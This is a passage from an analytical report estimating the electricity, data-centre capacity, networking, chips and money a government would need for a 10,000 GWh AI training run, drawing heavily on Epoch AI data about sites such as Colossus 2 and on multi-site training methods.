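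The 485 TWh figure is uncertain. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) gives 788 TWh for the same year, with 40% of it in the United States. The gap of about 300 TWh is a reason not to rely heavily on either number. It is clearer that data centres' consumption is rising. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that the IEA found 17% growth in 2025. On the IEA's lower total, that is an increase of about 70 TWh in one year, enough for seven of these runs.

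Only part of that electricity goes to AI. Ostrovsky estimates that in mid-2026 AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's peak demand. A 4.2 GW run might therefore take about a tenth of the world's AI power for more than three months. That electricity is already being generated and paid for, but many companies are using it in many places.

New York City uses about 50 TWh of electricity a year, so the run would use as much as the whole city does in 73 days. A 100-day run would draw nearly three-quarters of the city's average load of 5.7 GW. A 1 GW site draws about as much as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), so the 100-day run would draw as much as more than four million homes. The cluster's demand would be far more concentrated than the city's and would not fall at night the way the city's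 does.

Aluminium smelters are a closer comparison. They pass a strong current through molten material to make metal, and they must run day and night because the material solidifies if the power is off for too long. Epoch AI lists the Maaden smelter in Saudi Arabia at 1.2 GW and the one in Bahrain at 1.6 GW. A year-long training run would need about as much power as Maaden. A 100-day run would need more than both smelters combined, all at one site unless the developer split the run.

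A small country can support a very large load if it builds the generation for it, so the table's percentages alone don't show whether a country could power the run. Bahrain used only 38 TWh in 2024, and a 10 TWh run would be 26% of its yearly consumption, far over any sensible limit. Yet if its smelter runs at 1.6 GW all year, it uses 14 TWh, more than the training run and over a third of the national total. Building that much generation takes years, and investors will pay for it because a smelter keeps buying power for decades. A government that built 4 GW of power stations for a 100-day run would need to find another use for them afterwards, most likely more AI.

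## The largest AI data centres and how they get their power

No AI data centre operating in late 2026 could use 10,000 GWh in 100 days. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, would need about 11 months if every chip on the site worked on the same run. It is owned by SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI and now part of Musk's SpaceX.

### The sites

The table lists the five largest sites in Epoch AI's directory of 99 AI data centres as of the end of November 2026. It also includes Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is much smaller today but has the largest expansion under way.

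| Site | Users | Chips | First chips running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Days to use 10,000 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Nvidia B200 and B300 | October 2025 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 334 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | June 2025 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 402 |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | Nvidia B200 and B300 | September 2025 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 506 |
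| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Nvidia B300 | October 2025 | 676 MW | 770,000 | 616 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft and probably OpenAI | Nvidia B200 | October 2025 | 636 MW | 769,000 | 655 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft and probably OpenAI | Nvidia B200 | April 2026 | 369 MW | 446,000 | 1,129 |

The last column is 10,000 GWh divided by IT power, even though the 10,000 GWh includes cooling and electrical losses. Using IT power still gives a close estimate because facility power across the 99 sites is about 1.3 times IT power, but a training run's average draw is about three quarters of its peak. The average facility draw is therefore within 3% of the IT power.

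Individual sites can differ from this. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses a default ratio of 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Amazon and 1.4 for most others. With those ratios, Colossus 2 would need 318 days and New Carlisle 446. The time also depends on the load, which Epoch AI says typically averages 60–80% of a data centre's capacity. For Colossus 2, that range gives about 300 to 400 days.

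New Carlisle ranks second in power but third in computing capacity. Its Amazon Trainium2 chips provide two-thirds as much computing per megawatt as the chips at Colossus 2, so the same 10,000 GWh would power about a third less training there.

Together, the five largest sites have 4.4 GW of IT power and could use 10,000 GWh in 94 days. They are in five states, so a developer would have to link them over long distances, and their chips belong to five companies. Epoch AI knows of no site close to their size in any other country. Huawei's Horinger data centre in China had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in early November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

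### How fast sites are growing

Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold growth per year). The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months (3.3-fold per year), because newer chips do more computation per watt.

The computing trend is based on only ten record-holding data points. Epoch AI recalculated it 1,000 times with random errors added to the sizes and dates, and 90% of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

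A 100-day run would need a site with about 4.2 GW of IT power. If the power record keeps doubling every ten months from where Colossus 2 stands now, a site will reach that size in spring 2028. The projects now under construction are smaller. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 2,263 MW at that site in May 2028, enough to use 10,000 GWh in 184 days. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 2,064 MW at Meta's Louisiana site, but only at the end of 2029. The directory leaves out projects that have not broken ground, so a larger one could still appear, but its builders would have to work several times as fast as anyone has so far to have 4.2 GW ready by spring 2028.

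Projections for these sites have also tended to slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected that the Wisconsin site would reach 3.3 GW by late 2027. Microsoft has since redesigned most of the campus, and completion is now expected about half a year later. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a single revision on October 30 cut the projected capacity of QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, another site that should have restored the computing trend in late 2027, by almost 40%.

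The largest sites have still started operating quickly. Colossus 2 had its first chips running less than 8 months after land clearing began, and New Carlisle and Abilene took about 16 months each. Reaching 1 GW took longer. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those forecasts with what happened, using the default ratios of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for the others.

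| Site | Land clearing began | Forecast date for 1 GW | Actual date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 29 months |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | May 2026 | Probably 2027 | More than 4 years |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | March 2026 (borderline) | Stopped at about 0.9 GW | – |

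Every site was late, usually by two to four months, which is a small delay for projects of this size. Prometheus looks slower than it was because Meta cleared the land for its first buildings before the AI boom. Colossus 2 had a head start because xAI began with an existing building.

A government starting from bare land should therefore expect its first gigawatt to take about two years, or a little over one year if everything goes as well as it did in Memphis.

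### How outsiders estimate a site's power

Companies rarely publish how much power their data centres use, so most of these figures are estimates. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI identifies the chillers and cooling towers in the images and estimates how much computing they could cool. TechSpot reports that its model uses the number and diameter of the fans and the area each unit covers. If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip, which is more reliable than estimating from the cooling equipment. Building, water and air-pollution permits help to date the work and show what the owner plans to add.

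The cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because a fan removes more heat at higher speed and fan speed can't be determined from a photograph. In practice, the model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, and it differed by a factor of 1.5 or less from other checks, such as chip counts. Across all its methods, Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. For a site listed at 1,000 MW, that range is about 700 to 1,400 MW, so using 10,000 GWh would take between 300 and 580 days. The ranking is also uncertain, because the gap between Colossus 2 and New Carlisle is well within this margin.

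The evidence on Colossus 2's power capacity is unusually good. SpaceX gave chip numbers and power figures in its IPO filing, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares these with satellite images for June 2026. The filing implied at least 830 MW for the servers, the cooling equipment could handle about 850 MW, and the gas turbines could support about 900 MW. Satellite images are less useful at New Carlisle, where Amazon cools the chips with outside air and has no external cooling equipment to photograph. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on regulatory filings, chip efficiency and press reports instead.

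A data centre's opening date is harder to estimate than its size, because a finished building may still be empty. Epoch AI usually assumes that chips start running 150 days after the roof is complete. In April 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, posted that 200 MW was operational there. This was half of what Epoch AI had assumed, so it moved its estimate for the opening of the next two buildings from the start of April to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

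Heat can show which parts of a data centre are operating. Part of Meta's Prometheus data centre consists of large weatherproof tents, and on August 31 a drone filmed six of them with an infrared camera. Four had warm roof vents and two did not, while the gas plant next door was running at 69% of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* therefore counted four tents as operational.

### Getting a gigawatt to a site

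A developer that wants a gigawatt from the grid has to ask the local utility, which studies whether its power stations and lines can handle the extra load. Someone then has to build new lines and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. This can take a long time, as it did in Memphis.

xAI's first Colossus site began operating in Memphis in mid-2024 with an 8 MW grid connection and about a dozen gas turbines, according to Latitude Media. Cleanview, an energy data company, found a utility document showing that by May 2025 the city's utility was supplying the site with 150 MW and xAI had asked for 150 MW more. But Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the utility was still supplying less than 160 MW to xAI's two Memphis campuses combined.

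That month the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned company that generates most of the region's electricity, approved a request from a SpaceXAI affiliate for more than 100 MW. SpaceXAI has to build the lines and transformers itself. On November 29, Musk announced that SpaceXAI was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid at 500 kilovolts, which would add "almost a gigawatt". TVA has not confirmed the amount or a date.

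Transformers may take the longest to arrive. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), a memo from an investment firm, puts the wait at more than 160 weeks. If that single estimate is even roughly right, a company that ordered transformers after TVA's vote would receive them in late 2029. If SpaceXAI's new connection is close to working, the company must have ordered much earlier or found transformers that someone else had already bought.

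Existing electrical equipment can save a developer years. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 before the data centre, that could supply the first two buildings. Both were running by the end of 2025, before workers had finished a second, 1 GW substation. Closed factories and power stations that still have their grid connections would be good sites for a government to consider.

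New Carlisle and the Fairwater sites rely on the grid, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, but the grid is not always what delays a site. In Wisconsin, the regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The one building open there has 369 MW of IT power and would draw only about 500 MW in total, so Microsoft seems to be waiting mostly for its own construction.

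### Gas turbines and batteries

A developer that can't wait for the grid can generate its own electricity. In 2025 xAI bought the site of a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Colossus 2, and installed gas turbines there. Epoch AI suggests xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get approval faster. Satellite images from early September 2025 show several turbines not yet fully connected. Six weeks later they appeared to be connected, and the first 239 MW of computing was running.

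The main dispute has been over permits. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that a Reuters investigation found the company lacked federal air permits for more than 50 turbines it had installed in Mississippi. Mississippi has upheld a permit for 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 GW. A national government could change its permit rules, but it would have less influence over how quickly factories deliver turbines.

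Even 1.2 GW is too little for Colossus 2 at full load. With 1,246 MW of IT power, the site would draw about 1.7 GW at the default ratio of 1.4, and 1.5 GW at a ratio of 1.2, so the company has good reason to want a grid connection too. A site without one also has to keep some turbines idle as spares to cover repairs and breakdowns.

By the end of August 2026, Meta had put up twelve tents in the northern part of Prometheus. All appeared complete, but the gas plants that would power them were not running. Epoch AI estimates that six of the tents started operating by the end of November, when the first of those plants opened. The other six depend on a 250 MW plant that should open in the third quarter of 2028, so they could stand unused for almost two years.

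Many developers are planning the same approach. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to American data centres, more than 40 times the average power of the 100-day run. Companies will probably never build much of it. But developers are already building 6.8 GW of generation for Stargate, the group of sites that OpenAI and its partners are developing, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers intend to run the largest proposed campuses entirely off the grid.

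Sites that generate their own power need batteries too. The chips in a training run start and stop together, so the cluster's power demand can change sharply within seconds, faster than a gas turbine can adjust. Batteries supply or absorb the difference. They can be installed quickly. The ones at Colossus 2 were connected to the building by early September 2025, a little over six months after land clearing began, and looked complete by mid-October.

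### The next step up in size

On December 6, 2026, Musk forecast that the IT power of Colossus 2 would double to roughly 2.5 GW in about 30 days, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* from TMTPost. At that power, the site could use 10,000 GWh in about 167 days.

SpaceXAI may have enough chips for this. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that the company planned to add 660,000 chips by the end of the year. They would draw about 1.3 GW at the 2 kilowatts per chip that SpaceX's filing implies, although some are probably already running.

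Power and cooling are more doubtful. Doubling the IT power would take another 1.5 to 1.7 GW of facility power, but Musk's new grid connection would provide less than 1 GW. In August, Epoch AI expected the site to have enough permanent cooling for about 1.4 GW by February 2027. SpaceXAI has built faster than anyone else, but it took 16 months to reach its first gigawatt rather than the 12 it had projected. The site could plausibly expand a lot in early 2027, but it probably won't reach 2.5 GW by early January.

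SpaceX has also requested 6 GW for Colossus 3, a far larger campus proposed on about 750 acres in Cochise County, Arizona. If the 6 GW is facility power, the site could use 10,000 GWh in 93 days, enough for the 100-day run.

Colossus 3 would repeat the Memphis approach at a much larger scale. The Arizona broadcaster KJZZ reports that the data centre would use gas turbines until the local electricity cooperative could generate the full 6 GW, though SpaceX does not appear to have confirmed this. Generating 6 GW would take about 200 turbines of the size permitted at Southaven. SpaceX has offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades.

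The project still needs several approvals, according to Voltgrid News. The county's planning commission is due to vote on December 9, 2026, but Arizona's attorney general has asked it to wait. The state's utility regulator must approve the electricity contracts, and state environmental, water and geological agencies must review the application.

Building a 6 GW campus would then take almost four years at the pace of Colossus 2, where SpaceXAI added nearly 100 MW of IT power a month between April and November 2026. A campus that size would have about 4.3 GW of IT power.

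SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip and data-centre industries, expects SpaceX to go much faster. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX has 3.6 GW under construction across several sites and aims to build about 13 GW in 2027. SemiAnalysis thinks this target is possible and says it has already identified more than 9 GW of the planned capacity. Even half of the target would be far more than any single company has built in a year. The capacity would also be spread over several sites, so it would help a 100-day run only if the developer could link them.

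### Why one run can't have the whole site

Colossus 2 has far more computing power than any known training run needs. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the whole site could repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in about three weeks. Its owner has to find other work for the site for the rest of the year, and has sold much of the capacity to other companies.

Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of the first Colossus site, according to Epoch AI. Since June 2026, it has also used part of Colossus 2, alongside SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. Anthropic is the only user of the data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, but it uses the chips there for other work as well as training. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips across three states, about half of them in Indiana.

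Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If a training run got a matching third of Colossus 2's power, it would take 1,000 days to use 10,000 GWh. By then its methods and chips would be badly out of date. To finish within a year, the developer would have to move nearly all other work off the site. It would then lose customer income and the experiments that its next models depend on.

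There may also be technical limits. Epoch AI points out that a company might not use a data centre as a single training cluster even if a network connects all its servers. Colossus 2, for example, grew in stages and contains more than one generation of chips, so a run across the whole site would have to divide the work unevenly between older and newer chips.

A government would find it easier to reserve a site before it opens, since nobody would have to move out. The largest block of unopened capacity with a projected date is at Fairwater Wisconsin, where nine more buildings should open together in May 2028. Taking over a working site would mean negotiating with several companies. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI would also need somewhere else to run 824 MW of computing.

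## Splitting one training run across many sites

A government without a 4 GW site could still do the run by linking several smaller sites with enough fibre. Epoch AI has designed an even larger run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, and calculates that it would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. Companies already train models across neighbouring buildings, but their tests over 1,000 km have used only a few thousand chips.

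### Data parallelism

Computers process the training data in batches. After each batch, they update the model's weights using a gradient, which gives the adjustment each weight needs. Data parallelism divides each batch among the sites, with larger sites taking larger shares. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its share. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients and all make the same update, so their copies stay identical.

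Developers also split up the model. Tensor parallelism divides individual calculations between chips, which then have to exchange results constantly, so developers keep them close together. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of chips, which can be farther apart. Data parallelism usually works best over long distances, because sites exchange gradients only once per batch and can start sending them before they finish calculating.

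### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI picked 23 American gas plants, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, spread from Illinois to New Jersey and south to Georgia. In its design, a data centre next to each plant connects to a 4,800 km ring of fibre-optic cable. Together the sites have 10 GW of facility power, enough for about 3.7 million Nvidia chips of the B200's generation. At 30% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, those chips would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

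The design only makes sense if the chips spend little time waiting for gradients. Epoch AI checks this as follows:

1. The run trains a model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, more data barely improves the gradient. Epoch AI puts that size at 1.1 billion tokens.
2. Dividing the tokens by the batch size gives about 1.8 million batches. To finish in 100 days, the cluster has to process one every 4.8 seconds, or roughly 5.
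3. If the exchange may add no more than 5%, it has to finish within 250 milliseconds.
4. Signals in fibre take 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a trip round the ring takes 24 milliseconds. The switches add less than one.
5. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). A link that carries 6 petabits a second (Pbps) sends it in about 190 milliseconds, which brings the total to just under 220.

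A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that it would cost only $410 million ($290 million for burying the cable and $120 million for switches), compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the server racks.

The real price could be much higher. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that, according to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, Microsoft alone signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Microsoft is connecting far more than one ring of sites, but even $10 billion would add only about 4% to the cost of Epoch AI's cluster.

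The batch size is a shakier assumption. Epoch AI extrapolates it from research suggesting that the best size grows with the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek V3's largest batches had 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth of the assumed size. With batches that small, the cluster would process each one in less than 0.3 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange could nearly double the length of the run.

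Other assumptions are pessimistic. The 5% limit assumes that the chips are idle during the exchange, although much of the exchange can overlap with computation. Epoch AI also assumes that the entire run is pretraining, which it treats as the worst case. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are easier to spread across sites, because each site can generate attempts with its own copy of the model and send back only the results.

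### Scaling the design to 10,000 GWh

A 100-day run at 10 GW uses 24,000 GWh. The table scales Epoch AI's design down to 10,000 GWh but keeps its chips, 100-day duration, ratio of tokens to weights and square-root rule for batch size.

| | Epoch AI's design | Scaled to 10,000 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 10 GW | 4.2 GW |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Total weights | 72 trillion | 46 trillion |
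| Active weights | 4 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| Training tokens | 2,000 trillion | 1,300 trillion |
| Time per batch | 4.8 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Capacity of each link | 6 Pbps | 3 Pbps |

The smaller run needs only half the link capacity, because its model is smaller and its batches take longer. The network would cost around $300 million even if the ring were just as long, since most of the cost is digging.

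Epoch AI assumes that the sites draw full power throughout. With a more realistic load, the scaled-down run needs sites that can together supply its 5.6 GW peak. The eleven plants with the most spare capacity on Epoch AI's list have a combined 5.9 GW to spare. A state could therefore use eleven sites of about 400 to 800 MW instead of a single site, each no larger than data centres that companies have already built.

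Distance is a smaller obstacle than bandwidth. Even a 20,000 km ring would add only 100 milliseconds to each exchange. But sending the gradient of a model with 46 trillion weights through a cable like MAREA would take 3.7 seconds, more than half the time available for each batch. Allied countries on different continents would have to lay a lot of new cable to pool their data centres this way.

### What developers have done so far

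Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though Transformer notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects it used two to four buildings, drawing perhaps 40 MW in total.

Meta's paper *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. Meta uses data parallelism between the buildings, and only 11.3% of the network traffic travels between them. The company says the chips stayed busy and the network stayed stable during these runs. This is the best evidence that splitting a run works at a large scale, but the buildings are close together, and a 10,000 GWh run would use more than ten times as many chips.

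Two tests covered longer distances. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-weight model on 3,072 chips, first with all of them in one data centre and then with half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. Each data centre combined its own gradients before sending anything over the long link. The split run was more than 96% as fast as the single-site run, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. China Telecom tested a 177-billion-weight model on 1,024 chips over a 500 km loop of fibre between Tianjin and Beijing. According to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*, the test reached 97–99% of single-site performance.

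These results support Epoch AI's figure for the slowdown, but the models were much smaller, and a network that easily handles 340 billion weights might not handle 46 trillion.

Training a mixture of experts, as many modern models are, requires a larger exchange of data between sites. These models divide their weights into groups called experts and activate only a few for each token, but the gradient covers all the weights. In Epoch AI's design, the exchange is 18 times as large as for a model that uses all its weights and needs the same computation. Li and colleagues find that pipeline parallelism between buildings becomes the better choice as the number of experts grows.

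They also built a program that searches for the best way to divide a run. In tests and simulations, training ran up to 65% faster with the program's arrangements than with Meta's production settings. A government that used a single-region setup across its territory without adapting it could waste a lot of computing power.

Microsoft is building for training across distant sites on a much larger scale. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that a dedicated network connects the Fairwater sites so that they can work on the same training job, and that they are in different states because of land and power. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for this network. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said that developers need to be able to train across regions and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft does not report a completed run across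 the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites.

The two Fairwater sites currently have a combined IT power of about 1 GW and would take nearly 14 months to use 10,000 GWh. If the Wisconsin site expands as planned in May 2028, the two could use that much energy in about 144 days. Other companies also expect demand for links between distant sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are all pursuing networking across regions.

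### China's national network

China opened a research network in December 2025 that links 40 cities with 55,000 km of fibre. According to Gizmodo, its director, Liu Yunjie, told Chinese state media that the connected computing centres are 98% as efficient as a single centre. Liu also said that training a model with on the order of 100 billion parameters takes more than 500,000 rounds, each lasting about 16 seconds on the network, according to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). At that speed, training would take at least 93 days.

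In a public demonstration, the network moved 72 terabytes from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours. The Tom's Hardware article *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* puts this at about 100 gigabits a second. At that rate, sending the gradient for a single batch of the 10,000 GWh run would take about two hours. The fibres can carry many such channels at once, so the network's full capacity must be much higher. But the claim of 98% efficiency rests on controlled demonstrations, and it is weak evidence that China could link several gigawatts of chips.

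### Exchanging updates less often

Google DeepMind has developed a method called Decoupled DiLoCo that needs much less bandwidth. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. Each learner trains on its own data for many steps without waiting for the others. A central program collects parts of the model from the learners, merges the changes and sends the result back while training continues. If a learner breaks down or falls behind, the others keep training.

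*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using links of 2–5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods over such links. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional methods.

In Google's experiments, learners send one twenty-fourth of the model at every step. If that schedule worked for a model with 46 trillion weights, each learner would have to send around 5 terabits a second. That is not much more than the 3.2 terabits a second China Telecom used in its trial, and MAREA has many times the capacity needed, so training across an ocean would become realistic.

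The method can also reduce the time lost to chip failures. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, a rate they call aggressive. With 1.2 million chips, one would fail about every 26 seconds. A conventional cluster that can drop broken chips and continue would spend 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for one divided into eight learners. A 10,000 GWh run would need 1.5 to 2 million chips, so dividing it up might be worthwhile even at a single site.

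Learners can also join and leave during a run. In one experiment, Google quadrupled the number of learners for half of the computation, to imitate how spare capacity varies between day and night. The run took 38% less time, with no loss of quality. A state with surplus solar power could add sites during the day, though their expensive chips would sit idle at night.

All this depends on whether the method works for much larger models. Google found that it matched the quality of ordinary data parallelism in models with up to 9 billion weights, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues argue that it performs better relative to data parallelism as models grow. The model in the scaled-down run has 5,000 times as many weights as the largest one Google tested. In *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute*, Miller (2026) expects distributed computing to supplement the largest clusters rather than replace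 them.

### Why companies still prefer large sites

Epoch AI thinks that companies will build the biggest single sites they can and split training across sites only when no more such sites are available. Long links can fail, and a conventional run stops when one fails. Engineers also have to coordinate schedules and saved copies of the model across the network. Each site needs its own permits, builders and materials, and the cables between them need permission from every state they cross. A national government could probably speed up the permits, but it would still have to find enough engineers who can run such a system.

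A single site also allows a wider choice of training methods, because any method that works across distant sites works at one site too, but not vice versa. If researchers found a better method that needed constant communication between all the chips, a state with eleven scattered data centres might be unable to use it. The shift towards reinforcement learning currently favours scattered sites, though that could change.

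On the other hand, utilities often prefer smaller customers. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process, and a utility that builds lines for a multi-gigawatt customer risks losing its investment if the customer goes bankrupt. A utility can much more easily replace the tenant of a 400 MW site. Smaller sites would also make it easier for a government to reuse the power supply after a 100-day run.

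Epoch AI expects companies to build clusters above 10 GW as linked sites. A 10,000 GWh run over 100 days needs about half that capacity, so a company might well wait for one large campus. A government in a hurry has more reason to split the run across sites.

### What splitting leaves unchanged

Splitting the run helps a state that has enough electricity but cannot deliver it all to one place. The state still has to generate 10,000 GWh, an average of 4.2 GW for 100 days. If the country has only 2 GW to spare, dividing the load between ten substations won't help, and the state would have to train for longer or get help from another country.

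A split run also needs as many chips as a single-site run, at the same cost. Delays could increase its energy use. If the chips drew full power while waiting for gradients from other sites, a 5% slowdown would add 500 GWh, more than it took to train Grok 4.

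## The chips and the money the run needs

A state that built everything for a 100-day run would need about 2 million of Nvidia's B200-generation chips and about $180 billion. Spreading the run over a year would cut that to about 560,000 chips and $50 billion. The electricity would cost around $1 billion or less in either case. Only the United States and China could easily find $180 billion in a single year, but several other governments could find $50 billion.

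### How many chips

Epoch AI's 10 GW design has 3.7 million chips, or 2.7 kilowatts of facility power per chip. If every chip drew full power throughout, 10,000 GWh would run about 1.5 million chips for 100 days, or 420,000 for a year.

At a more realistic load of three quarters, each chip draws about 2 kilowatts on average, and the run needs 2.1 million chips for 100 days or 560,000 for a year. An estimate based on Colossus 2 is similar. That site has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s and would take 334 days to complete the run. One B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, so a site that finished in 100 days would need nearly 2 million B200s.

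A 100-day run on H100s would need about 3.3 million chips, because each draws less power, and would get less training out of the same energy. Nvidia has started shipping its newer Rubin chips, but Epoch AI had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

### How that compares with production

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.3 million B200s and B300s, its best chips at the time, between January and late October 2025. At that rate, the chips for the 100-day run would have taken about nine months to produce.

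Production has grown a lot since then. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in late October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. At the 2025 price of $43,000 for a B300, 2.1 million chips would cost about $90 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment, so the run would probably need about as many chips as Nvidia sells in three months.

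The large chip designers together sold the equivalent of about 3.9 million H100s in the third quarter of 2025, according to the same Epoch AI data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which implies nearly 10 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the 100-day run would need about seven weeks of world production, the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, and the year-long run about two weeks.

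Google could be an alternative supplier. Its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, which together have the computing power of 2 million H100s. At that rate, Google would need seven or eight months to supply enough chips for the 100-day run.

A government could not immediately buy seven weeks of world production, because other customers have ordered far ahead. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, for equipment, energy and other needs (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). A new buyer would have to wait, pay more than the others, or get a government with power over the suppliers to move it up the queue.

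Few governments have that power. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States are two of the main memory suppliers.

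All these stages are expanding. Industry analysts expected TSMC's packaging capacity to grow from 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. Sales of high-bandwidth memory roughly doubled in 2025, to $35 billion. But a shortage at any one stage limits the number of finished chips. TSMC typically finishes the processor about ten weeks before the chip goes on sale, so even a customer whose order came first would wait months unless it took chips meant for another customer.

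### Three prices for the same run

| What the government pays for | 100-day run | Year-long run |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.4–1 billion | $0.4–1 billion |
| A share of equipment that it reuses | $10–18 billion | $10–18 billion |
| A complete new site | $140–180 billion | $39–50 billion |

The electricity estimate is based on a price of $40–100 per megawatt-hour. American data centres pay about $83, according to Epoch AI, which would make the bill about $830 million. Generating power on site can cost more. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 went as high as about $200 per megawatt-hour, which would bring the total to $2 billion. If a government already had a suitable idle data centre, electricity would be nearly all of the run's extra cost.

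A government without a data centre has to raise the money to build one. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, a data centre for the 100-day run, which needs about 4.2 GW of IT power, would cost $183 billion, and one for the year-long run, which needs 1.14 GW, would cost $50 billion. The lower figures in the table assume a smaller site whose chips run at full power throughout.

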